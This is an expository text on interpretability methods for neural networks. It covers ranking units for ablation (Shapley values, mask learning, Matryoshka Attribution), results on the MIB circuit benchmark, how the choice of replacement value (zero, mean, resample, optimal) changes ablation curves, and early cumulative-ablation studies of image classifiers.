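The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, takes interactions into account by averaging a unit's contribution over all the circumstances in which it could be added. Start with every unit ablated, restore them in some order, and record how much the output rises when unit i returns. Its Shapley value φᵢ is the average rise over all n! orders. Equivalently,

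φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [m(S and i kept) − m(S kept)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other units. The values always add up to the total effect of ablating the whole network.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of units, so in a large network experimenters have to estimate them by sampling random removal orders. Each order takes n + 1 runs and gives one measurement for every unit. With 10,000 units, 100 orders take about a million runs per input, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many. Experimenters who have already measured complete random-order curves as a reference can reuse them as samples, because each step of a curve measures one unit's contribution in one order.

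Three small circuits show how the methods differ. Activities are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

| Method | Both needed: output is a × b | Either suffices: output is min(1, a + b) | One saturated unit: output is min(1, 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | 1 each | 0 each | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 1 each | 0 each | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 |
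| RelP | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 |

Unlike exact ablation, the last three methods give credit to both units when either one suffices. But they assign the same scores when both units are needed, so they don't distinguish the two circuits. Removing one unit destroys the output of the circuit that needs both and leaves the other circuit's output unchanged, so removing the units cumulatively does distinguish them.

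Greedy re-ranking, which Kadir and colleagues used in their head search, builds the ranking from cumulative tests. After each removal, it measures all the remaining units again to choose the next one. A full ranking takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 runs per input, or about 500,000 for 1,000 heads. Stopping after 20 removals reduces this to about 20,000.

Re-ranking can reveal a backup once the main unit is removed, but it is less useful for exact duplicates. Removing either duplicate alone has no effect, so the search removes other units with small effects first. Testing pairs could avoid this, but 1,000 heads form almost half a million pairs.

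### Learning the ranking

Researchers can also learn a ranking by gradient descent. In mask learning, each unit gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original activity it keeps, and counterfactual activity makes up the rest. The network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the masks to preserve the behaviour, and a penalty pushes as many masks as possible towards 0. Unlike single ablations, this method tests units in combination.

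The penalty introduces a new cutoff, because its strength determines the size of the resulting circuit. To draw a curve, the experimenter has to train new masks for each size. When Arora and colleagues did this for two mask-learning methods, it cost about 50 times as much as their own method, Matryoshka Attribution, which trains one ranking for all sizes. It starts with a score of 0 for every unit and repeats five steps:

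1. Pick a random budget k between 1 and n − 1, the number of units to keep.
2. Pick a random pair of prompts, an original and its counterfactual.
3. Turn the scores into a soft mask. Unit i gets the mask αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A numerical search finds the constant c for which the masks add up to k.
4. Run the network on the original prompt, setting each unit's activity to αᵢ times its own value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the counterfactual. Each unit computes its own value from earlier units that the masks have already altered.
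5. Measure the logit difference, compute its gradient with respect to the scores, and adjust them to increase it.

After training, the experimenter sorts the units by score and uses ordinary all-or-nothing ablation to test the ranking.

For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with the budget, and the order of the units never changes. The set for each budget therefore contains the set for every smaller budget, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

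The random budget spreads training across the whole ranking. The size of a unit's update is proportional to αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), which is largest when the mask is near one half. At a budget of 1, this factor is 0.21 for the first unit and 0.04 for the third, and at a budget of 2 the two values swap. Small budgets therefore mostly determine the order at the top of the ranking, while large budgets mostly determine the order at the bottom. The result doesn't depend on a cutoff because the training objective is an average over all budgets. If the budgets are equally likely and the objective is logit difference, that average is essentially the area under the retention curve, computed with soft masks, so the method trains almost directly on CPR.

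Restricting the result to one ranking can rule out the best set of units at some sizes. Suppose unit C supplies 0.4 of the output by itself, while A and B supply the other 0.6, but only together. The best single unit is C and the best pair is A and B, so no nested ranking can be optimal at both sizes. In practice, the restriction appears to make little difference. Arora and colleagues trained masks separately for each circuit size, without forcing the circuits to nest, and found that on average 97% of each smaller circuit lay inside the larger ones for one method and 90% for the other.

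The method is also closely related to integrated gradients. At the start all scores are equal, so every unit has the same mask, k/n, and the network runs on a blend of the two prompts in the same proportion at every unit. Arora and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent the first update is, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients with the mean score subtracted. Later updates differ because the masks become unequal, so training measures each unit's effect alongside units ranked near or above it. Switching off this learning lowered average CPR on heads and MLP blocks from 2.06 to 1.33, about the same as for expected gradients.

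### How the rankings compare on a benchmark

The MIB benchmark compares these methods on the same models and tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the ARC dataset. They analyse only the pairs of model and task where the model does the task well, which leaves twelve pairs if addition and subtraction count separately.

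Researchers find their circuits on training data, tune their methods on validation data, and can check them on a public test set. To get an official score, they upload their circuits or importance scores, which the organisers evaluate on a private test set. For indirect-object identification, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

The table gives CMD, the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and the full model's, so lower is better. The first column comes from a check against a known circuit.

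| Ranking | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact ablation, connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, connections | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
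| Integrated gradients over activations, connections | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, heads and blocks | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Learned mask, connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

Integrated gradients over inputs performed best on average on both CMD and CPR. Simple attribution patching often came close, as did the learned mask where it was feasible. Information flow routes, which does not intervene, identifies connections where the output of one component resembles the input of the next. It was usually better than random but much worse than the causal methods.

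Exact ablation gave the best ranking on GPT-2 but did poorly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures effects that gradient methods only approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. The method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and it assesses each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. The second reason also applies to gradient methods, although averaging gradients over blends gives some information about a network whose other units are partly ablated.

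For the known-circuit check, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do indirect-object identification through connections they had chosen in advance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from that circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Exact ablation scored 0.28, below chance, and integrated gradients over activations scored highest, at 0.81. A method that recovers the known circuit well can still give a poor curve elsewhere. A version of attribution patching that replaces activity with an average scored 0.78 on the known circuit, but its CMD on GPT-2 was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the usual version. A single model trained to have a tidy circuit may also be a poor guide to networks that developed their own circuits.

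Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison for heads and MLP blocks with more methods and new tuning. The table shows averages over the twelve combinations on validation data. Compactness is the accuracy-based area on a logarithmic axis. Higher is better for both scores.

| Ranking of heads and blocks | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
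| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 blends | 500–5,000 backward | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 blends | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 backward | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 backward | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Learned mask (sigmoid) | 3,000 backward | 1.48 | 0.31 |
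| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Five blends were too few for these units, and going from 10 to 30 made no difference. Expected gradients did as well as ten blends with a tenth of the compute, and better than exact ablation with less than a hundredth of its compute. The learned mask had the best CPR of the older methods but a low Compactness, because a mask trained for one circuit size is poor at identifying much smaller circuits.

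The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined rankings, and its best entry averaged the scores of attribution patching, both kinds of integrated gradients, and a learned mask initialised from gradient scores. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2, that entry had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs.

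Another team kept integrated gradients but changed how it selected connections from the scores. It recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose scores had an unstable sign. It also controlled the proportion of connections with positive scores, and assembled each circuit by integer programming instead of adding the next-best connection at each step. Its CMD was best or nearly best in most of the combinations it entered, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on indirect-object identification matched the best in GPT-2 (0.02) but was 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

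Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. They did not compare running times. The teams left out many combinations, so the averages of different entries are not comparable.

### What a score of 5.6 means

By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official MIB ranking. With connections as units, its average score on the private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It was ahead in every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%.

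These are CPR scores, so an average of 5.6 means the retained circuits exaggerate the behaviour. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, and complete ablation reverses it to −3. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5.6 would then have a logit difference of 30.6. The full model gives the right name about twenty times the probability of the wrong one, and the circuit would give it about twenty trillion times the probability. Such a circuit keeps the units that favour the answer and gives the units that oppose it their counterfactual activity, which favours the answer less strongly or not at all, depending on the unit.

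A high CPR also limits how closely a circuit can match the model. CMD is the average distance from 1, so it cannot be smaller than the distance between the average, CPR, and 1. The winning circuits have a mean CPR of 5.6, so their mean CMD must be at least about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. They are therefore much worse than random circuits at describing how strongly the model prefers its answer. The runner-up's circuits also overshoot, with a CMD of at least 0.95.

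Gradient methods can do well on both metrics because an experimenter can sort their scores by signed value for CPR and by absolute value for CMD. Sorting by absolute value isn't meaningful for Matryoshka scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so a score of zero does not mean "no effect".

To get circuits that match the model, an experimenter has to train on a different objective, such as the distance from the full model's output. The learned mask that Mueller and colleagues tested uses an objective of this kind. Arora and colleagues list CPR scores of 0.96, 0.98 and 1.08 for it on three combinations where Matryoshka Attribution scores 10.59, 4.03 and 7.24. The mask's CMD on the same three is 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20, so its circuits come close to reproducing the model and its low CPR is not a sign of failure.

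Much of the new method's lead disappears on Compactness, which is a bounded measure. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1, over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, the new method averaged a CPR of 6.2, against 1.5 for integrated gradients. But its Compactness was 0.56, against 0.60 for integrated gradients, so the gradient ranking was slightly better at finding small circuits that keep the right answer ahead. For connections in GPT-2 on indirect-object identification, choosing small budgets more often during training raised the new method's Compactness from 0.74 to 0.96, above the 0.90 of integrated gradients, and lowered its CPR only from 10.59 to 10.19.

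A learned ranking also depends on randomness in training. Arora and colleagues trained the version for heads and blocks three times. In most combinations CPR barely changed between runs, but on the ARC challenge set in Llama-3.1 the mean was 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43. Small differences in CPR are therefore meaningful only when measured over several training runs.

### When rankings choose different layers

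Rankings can differ on where in the network a behaviour takes place. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods gave mostly the same results as Matryoshka Attribution for attention heads but not for MLP blocks. Sovrano and colleagues report a more extreme difference for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, using individual coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs as units.

| Layers | Top 50 by integrated gradients | Top 50 by exact ablation |
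|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 42 |
| Last layers | 37 in layer 27 | 4 in layers 26 and 27 |

The early coordinates have very large effects. Ablating a single coordinate in layer 4 made the model fail almost every problem it had previously answered correctly. A deletion curve that follows the gradient ranking would begin mostly in the last layer and reach such coordinates only after the first 50 removals. This curve could make arithmetic look much more distributed than one that begins with those coordinates.

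Sovrano and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a difference between units that directly adjust the answer's logits and units that the computation requires. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the error in the gradient estimate, because the two rankings also used different measurements. For the gradient ranking, they compared pairs of prompts and estimated changes in the output. For the ablation ranking, they replaced activity with an average while the model generated its answer, and counted how many answers flipped. Replacing one coordinate with an average can also disturb the normalisation of all the others, so some early coordinates may matter more for keeping the network stable than for arithmetic.

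The exact ranking was not exhaustive either, because it came from the group search described earlier, which considered only coordinates that integrated gradients had shortlisted. The important early coordinates were therefore on that shortlist but outside its top 50. An experimenter can use a gradient method to narrow the candidates and exact ablation to order them, provided the shortlist is long. Here, a shortlist of 50 would have excluded every coordinate in layers 3 and 4.

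## What should replace a removed unit's activity?

A ranking determines which units to remove, but the experimenter must also choose what replaces their activity, because later layers need a number from every unit. Two experimenters with the same network, ranking and prompts can get different curves if they choose different replacements.

### The candidate values

Zero ablation sets the unit's activity to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over reference inputs. Resample ablation copies the unit's activity from another input, and counterfactual ablation is the version in which that input is a matched counterfactual prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, introduces optimal ablation, which sets the unit's activity to the constant that harms the model's performance least.

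| Replacement | The unit's new value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How much depends on anything the unit contributes, constant or varying? |
| Mean | Its average over reference inputs | How much depends on the way the unit varies across those inputs? |
| Resample | Its value on a random other input | What happens if the unit carries information about the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt | How much depends on the detail in which the two prompts differ? |
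| Optimal | The least damaging constant | How well could the rest of the network do without the unit's information? |

These questions can have different correct answers, even in a network that researchers understand completely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program instead of training. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. The connection belongs to the circuit if it is tested by zeroing, which destroys that information, but not if it is tested by resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

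Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the reference circuit assumed zeroing, so all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the reference circuit and ran all three methods on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

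The size of the damage also depends on the replacement. Suppose a unit's activity h is 1 on half of the inputs and 5 on the other half, the output equals h, and damage is the squared change in the output. The average damage from a constant a is

E[(h − a)²] = Var(h) + (a − mean of h)².

The first term, 4 in this example, is the unavoidable error from losing the information about whether the activity should be 1 or 5. The second is the error added by a badly chosen constant.

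| Replacement | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Mean (3), which is also the optimal constant here | 4 |
| Random resample | 8 |
| Zero | 13 |
| Counterfactual that always has the other value | 16 |

The mean is the best constant here only because the output is linear in the activity and damage is measured as squared error. In a real network, later layers may respond erratically to a 3, because this unit never produces that value and so they weren't trained on it. A constant of 1 or 5 might then do less damage than the mean.

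### States the network never meets

Like the mean, zero can be a value that the unit never comes close to in normal use. A resampled value is one that the unit does take, but it can conflict with the values of the units left unchanged. For example, halfway along a cumulative curve, some units may carry evidence that the answer is "Mary" and others that it is "John", a combination that no single sentence produces.

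The amount of conflict between the replaced and original activity changes along the curve. If all the replacement values come from the same second prompt, both ends of the curve are ordinary runs of the network, one on each prompt, and the conflict occurs at the points in between. If the values are zeros or means, the fully ablated end is a state that no prompt would produce.

The fully ablated model also sets the zero point of faithfulness. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 and a circuit's is 1.5. If zeroing everything gives a logit difference of 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. If replacing everything with counterfactual activity gives −3, a circuit with the same logit difference has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.75. Readers can therefore compare curves made with different replacements only if they also have the unnormalised values.

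### Choosing the least damaging constant

Li and Janson want to know how well the network could have done its task without a given component. They point out that ablation can reduce performance in two ways. It removes information about the input that the rest of the network needed, and only this effect shows how important the component is. It can also add misleading information, which they call spoofing. The new value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the activity of the intact units and produce a state that never occurred in training.

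To reduce spoofing, they search for the best constant. Let M(x) be the full model's output on input x, let M(x, a) be its output when the component has the value a, and let L be a loss that measures how far apart two outputs are. The optimal constant is

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where the average is over the inputs of the task. The component's importance is the loss that remains at a*. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

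No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant a*. A random replacement draws a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of those constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Zero, mean, random resample and optimal ablation all remove all the information the component carried about the current input, so if zeroing raises the loss more than a* does, the difference must be due to spoofing.

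This guarantee does not apply to counterfactual ablation because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original. The copied activity therefore still contains information about the input, some of which may help with the task. Matched prompts are also hard to write for behaviours less structured than filling in a name.

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, ablating attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. Their matched prompts used random other names, so the prompts favoured neither original name. The "counterfactual mean" is the unit's average activity over such prompts.

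| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, so nearly 90% of the apparent effect was spoofing. Even the mean did three times as much damage as the best constant. The last column compares the order of the components, which matters for cumulative curves. Zeroing gives an order that agrees only moderately with the counterfactual one, so it would change both the height of the curve and the sequence of removals. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as a reference because they consider it the best of the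 older methods where good matched prompts exist, but agreement with it does not prove that a method is right.

The choice of replacement also affects measurements of retained circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of each size under each replacement, measuring loss as the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. At 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. The gap was larger for smaller circuits. A retention curve drawn with optimal constants would therefore rise earlier and make the behaviour look more concentrated.

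Li and Janson also compared their circuits with one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the same task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the handmade one. Under the other replacements, even smaller optimised circuits had 84% to 85% less. Li and Janson conclude that the handmade circuit was nearly right and that spoofing by the ablated parts had raised its loss in the older tests. This is plausible, but fitted constants may also lower the loss of mediocre circuits, which would narrow the gap even if the handmade circuit were not nearly right.

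A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, shows a similar change in concentration. Li and Janson hid the subject's name in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restored the activity of a few layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. An earlier method hid the name by adding random noise to it, while Li and Janson replaced it with a fitted constant. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2%. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. A few late layers therefore had a large effect with the constant and most others had almost none, whereas with noise many layers had small effects.

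### Zero against mean in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had already compared zero and mean replacement on cumulative curves for image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they removed growing numbers of channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced each channel's activity either with zeros or with its average at each position in the map. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments.

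This is the opposite of the order that Li and Janson found in GPT-2. The networks' activation function may explain the difference. These classifiers use ReLU, which outputs 0 whenever its input is negative, so many units output 0 on most images. A unit that is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 1 gives the later layers weak evidence of its pattern in every image, whereas 0 is its most common value. Morcos and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they warn that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably hurt performance drastically.

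Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce the result in general. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each curve over 50 randomly initialized networks (35 for CIFAR-10). In a few cases, mean replacement made the networks slightly more robust than zeroing. The better choice depended on the activation function, the method used to prevent overfitting, the layer and the order of removal. On the digits and clothing, the mean was sometimes better in the first layer, though the difference was very small. Zero was usually better in the second layer, where the difference was larger.

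Zero worked best in ReLU networks trained with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, so later layers are trained on inputs that contain zeros. Li and Janson argue that dropout makes zero close to a neutral value, but they don't recommend retraining a network with dropout to study it. Retraining produces a different network, and dropout tends to spread the same computation over many units.

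Amjad and colleagues also note that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and changing the biases of the next layer, which are fixed numbers added to each neuron's input. If the neuron's mean is 2 and its weight into a later neuron is 0.5, mean ablation deletes the connection and adds 1 to the later neuron's bias. Zero ablation only deletes the connection. Both methods remove the same information, so any difference between their curves comes only from the change in biases.

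### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in a circuit test, one of which is the replacement value. The other five are how finely to divide the network, whether to remove components or the connections between them, which token positions to intervene at, whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

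They then varied the test of the handmade indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. The original test kept the circuit's attention heads at specified token positions and replaced the outputs of all other heads with a mean. This mean was computed from sentences with three unrelated names, about seven for each of 15 templates. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. This score is a simple ratio that, unlike faithfulness elsewhere, does not subtract the fully ablated output.

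| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections instead of heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (significant for heads, p = 0.00001, but not for connections) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher with each increase |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
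| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Miller and colleagues computed the mean from 100 sentences for the comparisons in the first three rows. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They point out that the circuit's discoverers would have been much less confident in it had they seen such scores, and might have included different connections. The score above 100% is especially awkward because it came from the version of the test that most closely matches the discoverers' claim, which described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

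The size of the reference set matters because the mean of a few sentences probably still contains traces of the particular names in them, and a larger set averages these out. Scores also varied between prompts when the method was fixed. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

A circuit for sports facts in Pythia 2.8B, another language model, shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. The model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activity with a mean, it got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. When they resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because the copied activity pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling and did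 much better with the mean. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit, so the 0% score does not refute their claim.

### Rankings that fail under zero ablation

The replacement can also change which ranking method looks best. Arora and colleagues repeated their comparison of ranking methods, using zeros instead of counterfactual activity both to compute the rankings and to test them. Matryoshka Attribution still performed well for every kind of unit they tried, but gradient methods that had been strong under counterfactual replacement did much worse.

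Two gradient methods, expected gradients and AttnLRP, were almost tied for heads and MLP blocks under counterfactual replacement, but AttnLRP did much better under zero ablation. Arora and colleagues present these results only as a plot and don't explain them. One possible reason is that expected gradients samples the network at states between the original and the replacement. Between two similar prompts, those states are fairly ordinary, but on the way to zero they may be so unusual that the gradients there poorly predict an ablation's effect. Matryoshka Attribution adjusts its ranking while many units are already partly zeroed, so it trains under conditions closer to the test.

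Arora and colleagues also had to correct the scale of Compactness, the accuracy-based area. Counterfactual activity favours the counterfactual answer, so a fully ablated model almost never prefers the original one. Zeros favour neither answer, so the model prefers the original about half the time by chance. On the grammar and arithmetic tasks, they therefore report 2 × Compactness − 1, which brings chance back to 0.

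A ranking with a good curve under zero ablation may not find the same units as one made with counterfactual replacement. Earlier work identified MLP neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1 that help compute answers to arithmetic-like tasks. With counterfactual replacement, Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons very highly under suitable training settings. With zero ablation, the results varied more from task to task. On questions about months, for example, the method ranked the neurons highly with one training algorithm but not with another.

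### Is any replacement neutral?

These results suggest the objection that, if every replacement brings its own distortions, a cumulative curve may measure the network's tolerance of strange values as much as its reliance on the removed units. Li and Janson largely accept that replacements bring distortions. One can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination of activities that no input would produce.

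They argue that a strange combination does no damage if the later layers process the new value just as they would have processed the old one. An ordinary state can also be misleading, for example if the replacement makes the network process the sentence as though it contained another name. They judge a replacement by whether it adds misleading information, which the excess over optimal ablation estimates.

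Miller and colleagues reply that researchers should first decide what the circuit is supposed to do. For the sentence about Mary and John, the network must predict that a name comes next and then select the right one. Zeroing a unit tests both steps, while replacing its activity with a mean over similar sentences tests only the choice between names, because every reference sentence also calls for a name. The two methods can therefore give different circuits without either being wrong. Specifying what the circuit does resolves the ambiguity in "the circuit for this task", but an unusual replacement value can still distort the result even when the question is well stated.

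Drawing the curve with several replacements is a further safeguard. If removing twenty units destroys a behaviour under zero, mean and resample ablation, the result can't be due to one odd replacement value. But agreement among these three is still limited evidence, because for the median component in GPT-2 they all did several times as much damage as the best constant. It therefore helps to include optimal ablation, which uses that constant.

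Optimal ablation also has limits. If a unit always conveys strong, exact information, there may be no neutral constant to replace its activity. Fitted constants may also activate a mechanism that the network does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the network's capacity, but they do not test this. The best constants also depend on which other units are removed, so they must be refitted for every point on a cumulative curve. This is practical for ten circuit sizes but not for a search over thousands of candidate sets.

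The direction of the distortion is often predictable, which helps an experimenter choose a cautious test. When odd values lower the output, a deletion curve falls too early, so the behaviour looks more concentrated than it is. A retention curve rises too late, because the odd values are in the many units outside the circuit, and the behaviour looks more distributed than it is. An experimenter who wants to show that a few units are necessary should therefore use the gentlest replacement available and check whether the output still collapses. A harsh replacement, such as resampling, is the more demanding test of whether a few units are sufficient.

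## What did the method first show in image classifiers?

Cheney and colleagues used cumulative ablation in 2017 to measure how robust convolutional networks are. A year later, Morcos and colleagues used it to study generalisation, or how well a network classifies images it was not trained on. A large network can reach near-perfect accuracy on its training images by memorising them, even if their labels are random. Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that memorises differs internally from one that has learned real patterns.

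### Memorising networks break sooner

The researchers trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each type of network, they shuffled the labels of a chosen share of the training images. Shuffled labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can only memorise them. The researchers then set growing numbers of units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images, since nothing learned from random labels can carry over to new images. In the digit network they removed units from every layer, and in the other two only from the last three layers.

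Morcos and colleagues repeated each curve with 10 random removal orders. Every curve starts near 100% accuracy and ends at chance. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly earlier than networks trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss. Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, and this too reduced accuracy more in the memorising networks.

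Morcos and colleagues describe the fragile networks as more reliant on "single directions". Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. An early fall in a random-order curve therefore suggests that the network needs many of its units, whereas in a ranked deletion curve it means that a few units carry the behaviour. The expected area under a random-order curve was 0.50 for both five-unit networks, A and B, so this area does not measure concentration.

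Morcos and colleagues trained networks to classify digits, using dropout to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of units at random during training. Even with shuffled labels, these networks kept almost all their training accuracy until the share of units removed after training reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can copy its information into just enough units to withstand the dropout used in training. The whole curve is needed because a test at a single point below the dropout rate would have missed this difference.

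### The area as a predictor of generalisation

Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on true labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalisation error, although they formed distinct clusters rather than a smooth line.

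The curve requires only training images, so its area might help researchers choose between networks without a separate test set. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. When they used the area to choose from 48 random combinations, they got one of the best five 83% of the time, but the best only 13% of the time. On average, test accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with the best combination. As a network that classified digits trained, the area began to fall when the training and test losses diverged, the usual sign of overfitting.

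El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020), in *AL2*, later used the area to evaluate a training method that penalises large activity in the last layer before classification. They trained digit classifiers with 75% of the labels wrong and removed increasing shares of that layer's activity at random. The table compares a network trained with dropout alone to one trained with dropout and the penalty. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the maximum area is 100.

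| Epoch | Test accuracy, dropout | Area, dropout | Test accuracy, with penalty | Area, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.7 | 94.4% | 78.5 |
| 300 | 95.9% | 76.2 | 95.0% | 78.8 |
| 500 | 82.0% | 60.2 | 92.2% | 73.6 |
| 700 | 55.4% | 41.4 | 91.7% | 71.6 |

With dropout alone, the area fell by five points between epochs 100 and 300, while test accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy collapsed afterwards, so the area gave some early warning. However, part of the agreement between area and accuracy probably comes from how the area is measured. When 75% of the labels are wrong, a network that recognises the digits matches only a quarter of them, so an area near 80 is possible only if El Helou and colleagues scored the answers against the true labels. The curve would then start at roughly the test accuracy, and a low start makes the area small even if the network is robust. Morcos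 and colleagues' shuffled-label experiments avoid this problem because every curve starts near 100%.

### Are selective units important?

Researchers often try to understand a classifier by looking for units that respond to one class, such as a channel that is active mainly for dogs. Morcos and colleagues measured this class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

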